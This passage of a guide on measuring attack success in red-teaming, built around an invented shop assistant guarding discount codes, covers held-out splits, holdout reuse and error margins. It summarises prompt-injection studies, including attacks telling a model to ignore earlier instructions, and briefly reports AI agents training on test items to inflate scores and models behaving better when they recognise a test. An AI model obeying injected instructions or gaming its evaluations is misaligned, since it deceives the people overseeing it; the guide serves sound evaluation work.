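| Reinforcement learning with one score per reply (GRPO) | 15.0% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD, Peng and colleagues' own method | 1.3% | 9.0% |

The defences ranked in the same order under the fixed attacks as under the trained attackers, but the fixed attacks gave little idea of how often a trained attacker would succeed. From the fixed attacks alone, Meta SecAlign would have seemed to stop most injections, but a trained attacker did almost as well against it as against no defence. Tuning on the test examples can't explain the 94.0%, because the attacker had trained on a different dataset.

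Peng and colleagues used one split and trained one attacker per defence, so their results do not show how much the rates would vary between training runs. Their scoring was strict, counting an attack as successful only if two language models each judged it successful three times. A human check of 300 outputs confirmed every verdict, but all 300 came from the fixed attacks, so the check does not show how accurately the models judged replies to the trained attackers.

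### People who cannot forget

The attack search must start fresh in each fold, which a program can do but a person can't. Each code is an inner goal in four of the five folds, so a contractor who has completed the first fold has already practised on every code she will be tested on in the other four.

If the shop hired a different contractor for each fold and assigned the folds at random, it would get an average over five people, but it couldn't tell whether a bad fold had easier codes or a more talented contractor. For human testers, a single split is usually better. The shop's registered plan already has one, with expired codes for practice and new ones for the test. All three testers face the same codes, so differences between their results come from the testers and from chance.

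In an automated search, the engineer can also carry information from one fold to the next. If she watches the first fold, she will see how her program fares on codes that later become outer goals, and any improvements she makes before the second fold may suit those codes. She should finish the program before the first fold begins and not change it until the last one ends. If the program uses a language model to invent attacks, she should also erase the model's conversation history and any notes it has saved before each fold.

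### What the folds cost

Suppose that a search takes 40 hours and that attacking one outer code takes up to two. If the shop uses 40 codes for the search and ten for the test, the bill is at most 40 + 10 × 2, or 60 hours. Rotating through five folds costs 5 × 40 + 50 × 2, or 300 hours. In general, with K folds and N goals, the cost is

K × (cost of one search) + N × (cost of attacking one goal)

The first term dominates for trained attackers, which take a lot of compute to develop and little to apply. The second often dominates for per-goal searches, in which case rotation adds proportionally less to the total.

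A shop can invent as many new promotions as it likes, so it might do better to keep one split and test on 50 outer codes, which would take 140 hours. That gives as many test codes as the full rotation, but only one campaign. Rotation is more attractive when goals are scarce, for example because experts have to write each one and check that it is harmful. It also shows how results vary from one campaign to the next, although the folds share so many inner goals that their results will probably vary less than those of entirely separate campaigns.

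### Fewer inner goals make a weaker attacker

Each of the five attackers in the example learns from 40 of the shop's 50 codes. With two folds, each attacker would learn from 25. An attacker with less practice will probably be weaker, so the nested estimate tends to fall somewhat below the success rate of an attacker who had practised on all 50.

The corresponding error for medical classifiers is a cautious one because it makes a classifier look slightly worse than it is, whereas in red-teaming the error makes the assistant look safer than it is. A developer who wanted a flattering result could get one by giving the search only five inner codes, while still following the nested procedure exactly.

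The shop can check for this by running the search with 10, 20 and 40 inner codes and scoring each attacker on the same outer codes. If the success rates are 12%, 19% and 20%, more practice would probably add little. If they are 12%, 19% and 27%, the attacker is still improving, and the shop should collect more inner codes or describe the 27% as the rate for an attacker with 40 codes to practise on.

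Too little practice and selection on the test goals push the rate in opposite directions, so a flawed test can give the right answer by accident. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals, shows this for cross-validation. With 40% of the data left out, selection made the estimated error too low. With 80% left out, the estimate was too high because the models had too little to learn from. Somewhere in between, the estimate must have been correct, but according to the study that point depends on the data, the method and the number of models tried. So even if a team's quick test agrees with a careful one this year, the quick test may still be flawed.

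### SIREN: one search, many splits

If running the whole search five times is too expensive, the shop can run it once and still separate the choice of method from its score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a procedure, called SIREN, for people who try many prompts to raise a model's score on ordinary benchmarks. The shop could apply it to its attacks as follows.

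1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of, say, ten methods.
2. Try all ten methods on a pool of codes that the search never touched.
3. Shuffle the pool and divide it into a choosing half and a scoring half.
4. Give each method a weight that depends on its success rate in the choosing half.
5. Multiply each method's weight by its success rate in the scoring half, and add up the results.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with, say, ten shuffles, and average the totals.

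If method i has a success rate sᵢ in the choosing half, its weight is proportional to exp(sᵢ/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the better methods. When τ is very low, nearly all the weight goes to the best one.

In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave every candidate the same true success rate of 59.6% and tested them all on 500 questions. They compared SIREN with the usual practice of reporting the best candidate's score on the same questions used to select it.

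| Candidates | Error when reporting the best score | Error with SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.5 points | −0.2 points |
| 10 | +3.1 points | +0.1 points |
| 50 | +4.0 points | −0.3 points |

A difference of a few points can decide a comparison. In simulated comparisons of two equally good systems, one with 50 candidates and the other with three, the system with 50 had the higher best score 94% of the time.

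Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 real models on mathematics and law questions, using two search methods and four budgets. On average, the best candidate scored between 1.0 and 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value, depending on the subject and search method. Much of this gap comes from how the reference value weights candidates rather than from a winner's curse. Zhang and colleagues set the weighting temperature to 1, which gives a candidate that answers 35% of questions correctly only about 1.1 times the weight of one that answers 25%. The reference value is therefore close to a plain average over the shortlist, which the best candidate would beat without any luck.

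Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two rules have different targets, so they also compared each rule's estimate with that rule's own performance on fresh questions. On that comparison, the average error was 0.22 points for reporting the best score and 0.24 points for SIREN. The winner's curse was small, presumably because the shortlists held only six or ten candidates and the pools held more than 1,100 questions. A red team with 20 methods and 50 codes has far more to gain from separating choice from scoring.

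A temperature of 1 would make the assistant look safer than it is, because it mixes all ten methods almost evenly, while an attacker who knows which method works best will use that one. The shop should set the temperature much lower. It could even give the best method all the weight, but when two methods are almost equally good, the choice flips between them from one shuffle to the next, and SIREN's formula for the margin of error leaves out this variation. In simulations, intervals that should have contained the right value 95% of the time did so as little as 89.8% of the time when one candidate took all the weight. With smoother weights, the figure never fell below 93.7%.

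SIREN's main limitation is that it treats the completed search as fixed. In the earlier example, contractors who think of poems obtain 60% of the codes and the rest obtain 4%. If the shop's contractor thought of them, SIREN's estimate would be about 60%, with a margin of error that reflects the choice of codes and methods but not her luck in thinking of poems. Zhang and colleagues state this condition and leave fully open-ended adaptive search to future work. SIREN is a good way to score a shortlist the shop already has, whereas the nested procedure also tests the search that produced it.

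### Why the result is not a worst case

A nested rate is an average over goals for one way of attacking, so a low rate can hide a single serious failure. An assistant that reveals its birthday discount code to everyone but never reveals its other 49 codes has a rate of 2%, even if the birthday code takes 90% off every order.

Another attacker may also do much better. Before training their own attackers, Peng and colleagues tried a simpler attack that adjusted its format to the target model. Against Meta SecAlign, it succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the trained attacker. Both attacks were adaptive, but a perfect nested split with the simpler one would have given a precise, unbiased estimate of about 5.5% and made the model look safe.

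Nasr and colleagues found similar gaps. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the people in the competition succeeded every time. The human figure counts a success if any participant managed it, so it measures the group's combined results rather than a typical attacker's, but it still shows that the search missed weaknesses people could find. The search also did better when it was told how a defence works. Its success rate against a defence called MELON was 76% without that information and 95% with full details.

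No experiment can try every attacker, so Nasr and colleagues say an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They want evaluators to try as hard as they can to break a defence before reporting that they failed. The nested procedure doesn't make attackers stronger, so the shop still has to find capable testers, give them enough time, and tell them how the defence works if real attackers might know.

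A high nested rate is easier to interpret than a low one. If a search achieves 60% on codes it never saw, the strongest attacker with the same access and budget must achieve at least 60%, apart from sampling error. A rate of 3% could mean either that the assistant is hard to attack or that the contractor was not very good.

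## Comparing models and reusing an attack set

The nested procedure measures one model at a time, but the garden shop often needs to compare two, either to choose between suppliers or to check whether a new version is safer than the old one. Attacks selected because they worked on one model make the other look safer, as happened with the two versions that each failed on 500 of 10,000 prompts. Evaluators can avoid this by running a fresh search against each model, using a fixed attack set built on models outside the comparison, or testing the attacks found against each model on every other model and tabulating the results.

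### A fresh search against each model

The shop could have testers run a complete search against each assistant with the same budget, then score the assistants on the same new codes. The result shows which assistant better resists an attacker who can practise on it.

Peng and colleagues compared defences against prompt injection by training a separate attacker against each version of the target, on the same budget, so that no version had the advantage of facing attacks designed for another. The attackers succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta SecAlign, 61.2% against GRPO and 9.0% against SecOPD.

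An equal budget does not guarantee equally good attacks, however. A search that learns from its successes may stall against the safer model if that model almost never fails, which would exaggerate the difference between the models. With only one campaign per model, the comparison also depends partly on luck. Human attackers carry ideas from the first model they attack to the second, so half should start with each model.

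The judge can favour one model too. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. The judge raises more false alarms on one model and misses more failures on the other, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Evaluators should therefore check the judge on each model separately.

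### A fixed set built on outside models

A design that takes less work is to develop attacks on models C and D and try them on A and B. This shows whether A or B better resists attacks that nobody tuned on either, such as those that circulate on forums. C and D should not share a pretrained base with A or B, because attacks developed on one model tend to work on related models.

The ranking can depend on the mix of attacks in the set. In Peng and colleagues' fixed tests, plain instructions added to the end of a document succeeded 23.5% of the time against Meta SecAlign and 2.9% against GRPO. Attacks that imitate the end of the model's reply and then give it a new task succeeded 7.4% of the time against Meta SecAlign and 9.7% against GRPO, so Meta SecAlign would have ranked ahead on a set made only of these attacks.

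A fixed attack set can also rank models differently from a fresh search. On AgentDojo's simulated office and banking tasks, a fixed attack succeeded 0.7% of the time against GRPO and 4.7% against SecOPD, whereas trained attackers succeeded more often against GRPO. The tasks differed as well as the attacks, so this doesn't prove that the fixed attack caused the reversal. Without an attack, GRPO completed 82.5% of the users' own tasks and SecOPD completed 90.7%. A model that carries out fewer requests of any kind will also carry out fewer from attackers, so a comparison should report ordinary performance alongside the attack results.

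### A table of sources and targets

The shop can combine the two designs by running a search against each of three models, then trying each set of attacks on all three models with codes that no search has used. These results are invented.

| Attacks developed on | Success against A | Success against B | Success against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% | 27% |
| B | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| C | 27% | 12% | 73% |

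The diagonal cells contain the three fresh searches, and the shop should compare them only with each other. Their success rates are equal, so an attacker who can practise on her target will do as well against B as against A. The other cells describe attackers who practised elsewhere, who succeed 12% of the time against B and 27% or 50% of the time against A. B is therefore the better choice if the supplier can stop attackers from practising on it, and otherwise no better than A. When comparing only A and B, the bottom row is the fixed outside set.

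The diagonal cell is often the highest in its row because attacks fit the model they came from. With log-odds, the shop can estimate this home advantage for A and B:

(AA + BB − AB − BA) / 2

The first letter is the source of the attacks and the second is the target. Differences in attack strength and model safety cancel out. The four log-odds are about 1, 1, −2 and 0, so the average home advantage is 2.

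Averaging whole columns would be a mistake, since a model can look safer simply because nobody ran a search against it. A's average is 50% and B's is 32%, but without the row of attacks developed on B, B's average falls to 12% while A's stays at 50%. The rows must also include attacks that failed on their source, or the diagonal would start at 100% however safe the models were.

### Testing a model after a patch

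Developers often train a model on the attacks that a red team found and then announce that those attacks no longer work. Suppose the shop's contractor has kept successful attacks from 12 families. The developers train the assistant on half the attacks from eight of the families, and hold out the other half and all the attacks from the remaining four. The shop then runs four tests on the assistant as it was before this training and as it is after. These numbers are also invented.

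| Test | Old version | Patched version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks used in training | 60% | 0% |
| Held-out attacks from the same families | 60% | 5% |
| Attacks from the four new families | 55% | 35% |
| New campaign, up to 100 messages per code | 30% | 28% |

The first three rows give the share of kept attacks that obtain a code, and the last row gives the share of codes that new testers obtain, so the percentages can be compared across a row but not down a column. Both columns come from new runs, to account for the winner's curse.

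The shop can claim from the 0% that those particular messages no longer work. The model might have memorised them, or it might now refuse anything that mentions a promotion. A test with ordinary customers' questions would reveal the second problem. The fall to 5% supports the broader claim that the patch also stops new wordings of the same tricks. This matters if the main threat is people who copy attacks from one another.

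The third row suggests that some of the protection carries over to other tricks, although four families are a small sample. Only the last row measures whether a skilled attacker is worse off, and a two-point difference on 50 codes is no real evidence that they are. The shop can't use the first three rows to argue that the assistant no longer needs a filter on its replies.

The last rate can stay almost the same even when the others improve a lot, because an attacker needs only one method that works. The testers find within a few messages that manager stories fail, and they use the rest of the budget on something else. The patch may still have slowed the testers down. If the share of codes they obtain within ten messages has fallen from 15% to 4%, the patch helps against casual attackers but hardly at all against patient ones.

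Peng and colleagues' results for Meta SecAlign nearly fit this pattern. Attacks that order the model to ignore its earlier instructions succeeded 79.7% of the time against the undefended model and 5.6% of the time against Meta SecAlign. But newly trained attackers did almost as well against Meta SecAlign as against the undefended model.

### Using up a test set without reading it

A team can exhaust a held-out set even if it sees only the scores. Suppose the developers save 20 checkpoints while training the assistant, and each would fail on 10% of attacks in the long run. The custodian tests every checkpoint on 200 held-out attacks and reports how many times each one failed, and the developers keep the checkpoint with the fewest failures. Because of the winner's curse, that checkpoint's measured failure rate will average about 6% if the results vary independently, and somewhat more if the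 checkpoints tend to fail on the same attacks.

Release decisions can have the same effect over several months. Suppose the shop will launch only if the measured failure rate is below 10%, and every version it builds has a true rate of 12%. Each version has about a 16% chance of passing by luck. If the shop tests five such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 60%.

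Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why this is hard to correct afterwards. If the team had listed all its candidates before seeing any scores, it could correct for the number of candidates. But when each score influences what the team builds next, later versions depend on the test set in ways that this correction doesn't account for.

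In the worst case, people can learn a great deal about a test set's hidden answers from scores alone. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions in which an entrant submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored above half, and takes a majority vote on each question. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, a rough calculation puts the final score at about 61%, although the entrant would still score 50% on new questions.

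### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm for answering many questions about a test set while revealing little about it. Developers access the held-out attacks only through the algorithm. In the shop example, it works as follows.

1. The custodian sets a threshold, such as one percentage point, and a budget for the number of disagreements the algorithm may reveal.
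2. The developers submit a version, and the algorithm computes its failure rate on both the development attacks and the held-out attacks.
3. If the two rates differ by less than the threshold, with some random noise added, the algorithm returns the development rate. The developers learn only that the held-out rate is similar.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out rate with noise added, and the budget falls by one.
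5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

For example, if a version of the model fails on 4% of the development attacks and 4.5% of the held-out attacks, the developers will probably see 4%. If the next version fails on 1% of the development attacks and 9% of the held-out attacks, they will see a figure near 9% and use up part of the budget.

The noise prevents developers from working out how the model did on individual attacks. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the algorithm can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided few of the questions reveal a disagreement. The proof assumes that the held-out items are independent draws from one distribution.

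The guarantee has little practical value for a team with 200 attacks. Under the theorem's constants, a team would need about a million held-out attacks to answer ten questions to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one disagreement. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones, so the method may work with far fewer attacks, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

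Once the developers have trained on the development attacks, the two rates will differ for almost every version, so each question will use up some of the budget. The theorem also holds if the first estimate comes from another source, so the shop could use a third set that the developers can see but never train on.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method reveals a new score only when a version clearly beats the best one so far.

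1. The custodian chooses a step, such as two percentage points.
2. The developers submit a version, and the custodian computes its failure rate on the hidden attacks.
3. If the rate beats the published best by more than the step, she publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise she repeats the previous best.

| Version | Failure rate on the hidden attacks | Rate the developers see |
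|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | 20% |
| 2 | 19.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 14.7% | 14% |
| 4 | 13.1% | 14% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10% |

Small differences are often due to chance, and the Ladder keeps developers from pursuing them. The published rate can improve only a limited number of times before it reaches zero, which also limits how much developers can learn about the set. However, they get no accurate score for versions that fail to improve. Blum and Hardt also offer a variant that requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference between the two versions, instead of a fixed step.

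They tried that variant on 1,785 real entries to a machine learning contest hosted by Kaggle, and the rankings hardly changed. The variant also remained fairly accurate under the majority-vote attack, which made the usual leaderboard highly inaccurate. Separate accounts weaken the protection. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If two teams at the shop exchange notes, they should therefore share one Ladder.

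*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) used a stricter version that reveals only whether a submission improved on the previous best. With 5,000 test items, at most 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the paper's formula gives a margin of 2.4 percentage points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. With 200 attacks and the same limits, the margins are about 12 and 23 points. These margins are wider than necessary when failure rates are low, but they assume that the attacks are independent, and attacks from the same family are not.

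### Evidence from reused test sets

Machine learning researchers have reused test sets for years with less harm than this theory might suggest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for two image benchmarks by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

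Each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and each point on the old CIFAR-10 set with about 1.7, so newer models tended to lose less than older ones. If overfitting to the old sets had caused the drop, newer models should have lost more, because their designers had had longer to tune on those sets. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder.

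Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test, because entrants see their scores on one part of the data while the final ranking uses another part that Kaggle scores only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the rankings on the two parts in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a study of automated tuning, found that choosing by validation score did no harm in about 60% of runs and some harm in the rest.

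Bertran and colleagues recently tested AI agents, which can try far more versions of a model than a person can. Agents built on Claude Opus developed models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred attempts each. When the agents saw only scores, their models performed about as well on the reused set as on an untouched set. The researchers then gave agents the test items and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on the reused set was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than on the untouched set. Some agents had trained on the test items.

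### Whether the reassurance extends to attacks

Red-teaming lacks several of the conditions behind these results, including large test sets. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that test sets in machine learning usually have at least 10,000 items. HarmBench has 410 test behaviours, and the shop has 200 attacks from a few families.

Kaggle entrants also normally get a score without the answers, whereas safety developers often read the conversations in which their model failed so that they can fix it. Their situation is closer to the one in which Bertran and colleagues' agents overfitted.

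The number of possible answers may also matter. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows that test sets with many possible answers are harder to overfit than those with two. A judge's verdict on an attack usually has only two values. The comparison with Kaggle is imperfect because an entrant has to guess the answers, while a developer already knows that every attack in the set should fail. She can get a perfect score with an assistant that refuses every request, so making the assistant refuse whatever resembles the test is a bigger risk than discovering hidden answers.

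Attackers also abandon tricks that stop working, whereas people don't change the photographs they take because a classifier has learned to recognise them. An attack set can therefore lose its value even if nobody overfits to it.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that reusing a test set does only mild harm partly because the models people test are similar. That condition probably does hold for the shop's assistant, since its successive versions will tend to fail on the same attacks. This makes it less likely that a version will score best by luck.

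Even where the reassurance applies, it is mainly about rankings. On Recht and colleagues' new CIFAR-10 test set, the best model stayed first, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. A company that only wants the safer of two assistants could accept such a rise, but one that has promised a failure rate below 2% could not.

### Refreshing and retiring a set

It is safest to assume that an attack set loses some of its value as a held-out test once its scores have influenced a decision, and all of it once developers have read the attacks. Recht and colleagues point out that the easiest way to check for overfitting would have been to collect a larger set at the start, split it at random and hide one part for several years. The shop can do the same by randomly assigning whole families of attacks to several sealed sets and opening one set at a time. Because attacks become outdated, it should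 also add new ones from each year's campaigns.

When the shop changes attack sets, it should run the old and new sets side by side at least once. That comparison should include an outside model that nobody tuned on either set, as in this invented example.

| Model | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Outside model | 20% | 26% |
| Shop's assistant after a year of tuning | 6% | 19% |

The outside model's results suggest that the new set is somewhat harder. The same increase in log-odds would raise the failure rate of the shop's assistant from 6% to about 8%. The assistant fails on 19% of the new set, and the other 11 points are probably due to a year of tuning on the old set, though chance or a special fit between the assistant and the new attacks could also contribute. Without the outside model, the shop could not tell whether the failure rate rose because the new set was harder or because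 the assistant was overfitted to the old one. The shop should also run the previous version of the assistant on both sets, so that its record of progress stays continuous when it retires the old set.

The shop should decide in advance when to retire a set. Reasonable rules would be to retire it when any of these happens:

- its scores have influenced a fixed number of decisions, such as five choices of checkpoint or release
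- someone has published the attacks, or developers have read attacks from most of its families
- a side-by-side run shows a gap like the one in the table
- almost every attack fails, even against models without the defence

If the exposure log shows that developers have seen only one family, the shop can retire that family and keep the rest.

A retired set is still useful for regression testing, which checks that old faults have not come back. The developers can now read the attacks, train on them and run them on every new version. If one starts to work again, they should find out why before release. The team should report the result as a count, such as "2 of 200 retired attacks succeeded", and never as the assistant's current attack success rate. It should not put retired attacks back into a held-out set, even after the developers who read them have left, because later versions may have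 inherited the effects of training on them.

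## Sample size, error margins and statistical corrections

A held-out set stops selection from inflating a rate, but the rate still depends on which goals the evaluators happened to sample, so every rate needs an error margin.

### The exact binomial interval

Suppose a tester obtains 4 of 50 randomly drawn codes, or 8%. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with this count. Its upper end is the rate at which 4 or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the rate at which 4 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 4 out of 50, the interval runs from 2.2% to 19.2%.

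The shop's plan allows a launch without a filter if the measured rate is below 10%. With 4 codes out of 50 (8%), the shop would launch, although the true rate could be almost twice the limit. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 10%, the shop could launch only if the tester obtained at most one code.

The calculation is simpler when there are no failures at all. A model with a true failure rate of p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of

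p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 520 independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.57%, or one in 174, with 95% confidence. If 50 attempts produce no codes, the upper bound is weaker, at 5.8%. The rule of three approximates these bounds by dividing three by the number of trials.

A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but not against rare ones. Kaur calculates that a model with a failure rate of 1% would get through 520 prompts without a failure only 0.5% of the time. With a failure rate of 0.1%, it would do so 59% of the time. Evaluators would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

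These intervals account for chance in which codes were drawn, but not in which testers were chosen. If the shop's three testers obtain 24%, 30% and 36% of the codes, the average is 30%, and the standard 95% interval for a mean of three values (based on Student's t distribution) is about ±15 points. This wider margin reflects differences between testers but not chance in the draw of codes, because all three testers attacked the same 50.

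### Sample sizes for comparing two models

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Suppose evaluators test each model on a separate sample, want 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of announcing an improvement that isn't there. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials they need per model is about

n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Kaur reports that evaluators comparing two models need roughly 3,679 prompts per model to detect a fall in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, or 4,670 if the test also has to detect a rise. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, they would detect the fall only 23% of the time. However, 520 prompts are enough to show that a single model's failure rate is below 1%, if none of them succeeds.

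For the shop's codes, the formula gives a sample size of about 230 per version to detect a fall from 30% to 20%, and about 6,400 to detect a fall from 30% to 28%, like the one after the invented patch. The shop plans only 400 promotions, which is too few to detect the smaller change.

Sending the same prompts to both models reduces the number of prompts needed, because only the prompts on which the models differ count towards the comparison. If every prompt that defeats the safer model also defeats the other one, roughly 1,300 shared prompts would be enough to detect the fall from 1% to 0.5%. The reduction is smaller when fewer prompts defeat both models.

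### Attack families and the design effect

These calculations assume independent trials, but attacks from the same family tend to succeed or fail together. The usual allowance for this is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of attacks per family and ρ is the correlation between the results of two attacks in the same family. Dividing the number of attacks by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 variants per family and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, which leaves about 29% of the nominal sample.

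If the shop has 500 attacks in 20 such families, they give about as much information as 147 independent attacks. At a success rate of 20%, the margin of error is about ±6.5 points, compared with ±3.5 for 500 independent attacks. Writing another 25 variants for each family would raise the effective sample size only to 169, and it would stay below 200 however many variants were added. Adding 20 new families of 25 attacks each would raise it to 294.

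Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Evaluators can report the exact interval on the original counts alongside one from a beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies between families. Clustering also makes zero successful attacks a more likely result, so the 0.57% upper limit is too low if the 520 prompts came from a few dozen templates.

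### How much a failed search proves

If an expert attacks the assistant for a week and obtains nothing, that counts as one trial, however many messages she sent. The rule of three gives no useful bound from a single trial, but her failure can still be strong evidence that the model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same search would have succeeded on an unsafe model and on a safe one.

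Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. After n independent failed campaigns, the odds that the model is unsafe are the original odds multiplied by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The table applies this to a single failed campaign. The last two rows use Kaur's illustrative rates.

| Search | Succeeds on an unsafe model | Succeeds on a safe model | Failure divides the odds of "unsafe" by |
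|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 5% | 1% | 1.04 |
| Separates the two | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Defeats nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 1.5 |

A weak search fails against almost any model, so its failure is little evidence that the model is safe. The failure of a search that defeats nearly every model is also weak evidence, because it is almost as unlikely against a safe model as against an unsafe one. One campaign with the search in the middle row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would when used to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% one.

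The amount of evidence the shop needs depends on how much worse an unsafe launch would be than a needless delay. Suppose it would be 100 times as bad, and the shop initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Under Kaur's decision rule, the evidence must then divide the odds that the model is unsafe by at least 100. If the campaigns are independent, two failed campaigns of the middle kind would divide those odds by 81, which is not enough, and three would divide them by 729, which is.

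To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the fault. The shop could plant a weakness in a copy of the assistant and give it to testers who don't know which copy they have. If the testers never find the planted weakness, their failure to find one in the real assistant is little evidence that it has none. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the search found the fault in them.

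The planted weakness should be about as hard to find as the ones the shop fears. If the shop deleted the instruction to keep codes secret, any tester would succeed, so the control would not measure the tester's ability to find subtler faults. The control also needs enough runs, because three successes in three campaigns show with 95% confidence only that q₁ is above 37%, and ten out of ten only that it is above 74%. q₁ can also be misleading if the model being tested recognises a test and behaves better during it, because the same search may find less in that model than in the control.

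The success rate on safe models, q₀, is harder to estimate because the shop would need an assistant it already knows is acceptable. Evaluators who can't measure q₀ can use a cautious upper limit, which makes the failed search weaker evidence of safety.

### The price of splitting

Holding out goals widens the error margin. If the shop has 400 independent goals and the attacks' true success rate is 20%, it could divide the goals in several ways.

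| Goals for the search | Goals for the test | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | ±3.9 points |
| 100 | 300 | ±4.5 points |
| 200 | 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 300 | 100 | ±7.8 points |

Halving the test set widens the margin of error by about 40%. Using all 400 goals for both the search and the test would give the narrowest margin, but the measured attack success rate would be inflated because the attacks were selected on the same goals.

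A smaller search set makes the contractor more likely to choose the weaker method. Suppose one method truly succeeds on 30% of goals and another on 20%, and their results are independent. If she tried both on 100 goals, she would pick the weaker one about 5% of the time, which would lower her success rate by 0.5 percentage points on average. With 50 goals, she would pick it about 12% of the time, and the average loss would be 1.2 points.

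The shop should first give the attack search enough goals that adding more would no longer improve it, then use the rest for the test. With only 50 goals, there may not be enough for both, since testing on 25 gives an error margin of about ±16 points. It would be better to run the search on substitutes that are easy to obtain, such as expired codes, and save all 50 goals for the test.

When substitutes aren't available, cross-fitting can recover some of the loss. This is the nested procedure with two folds. The evaluator chooses the best method on each half of the goals, scores it on the other half and averages the two scores.

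Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, simulated experiments in which someone tries two options and adopts the better one. Cross-fitting uses each half of the data to choose the option that is scored on the other half. It was among the best ways to remove bias when the options were similar, but its intervals could be too narrow in small samples. A likely reason is that the formula treats the two scores as independent, although each half of the data affects both. A single split avoids this problem, and if results are yes-or-no, an exact binomial interval can be calculated for the test half.

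### Correcting the best result on a list

A red team that has already tried its list of methods on all its goals has no goals left for a held-out test. If it kept every result, it can still estimate how much luck contributed to the best score. *SOTA or Luck?* does this for model leaderboards with an m-out-of-N bootstrap, which repeats the selection of the best model on random samples of the data. The same approach would work for attack methods as follows.

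1. Make a table with a row for each of the N goals and a column for each method.
2. Draw m rows at random, with replacement, where m is smaller than N. The paper uses N to the power 0.9, which is 268 for 500 rows.
3. Find the best method in this sample, and subtract its score on the full table from its score in the sample.
4. Repeat this B times, average the differences and scale the average to the full sample size.

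If w is the best method in sample b, S_b(w) its score there and S(w) its score on the full table, the correction is

√(m/N) × (1/B) Σ [S_b(w) − S(w)], summed over the B samples

The shop subtracts this from the best method's score. Drawing whole rows preserves the tendency of methods to succeed on the same easy goals. Drawing fewer than N rows matters when the leading methods are nearly tied. With a full N rows, the small observed gaps between them count as real, although they may be luck. A smaller sample is noisier, so the methods' ranking changes more often.

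On a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, with 173 AI systems and 500 software tasks, the correction lowered the top score from 79.2% to 78.3%. In the split-half comparison described earlier, it reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points across 14 benchmarks.

The method was less reliable on small benchmarks. On one with only 50 tasks, 25 in each half, it reduced the error from 7.8 points to 3.2. On another of the same size, it turned an overstatement of 4.4 points into an understatement of 1.6. The method also assumes that tasks are independent. Treating three categories of customer-service problem as clusters raised the correction for one benchmark from 0.18 to 1.05 points, so an attack set with few attack families could be just as sensitive to clustering.

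Shrinkage instead pulls every score towards the average of the list:

corrected score = α × own score + (1 − α) × average score, with α = V / (V + s²)

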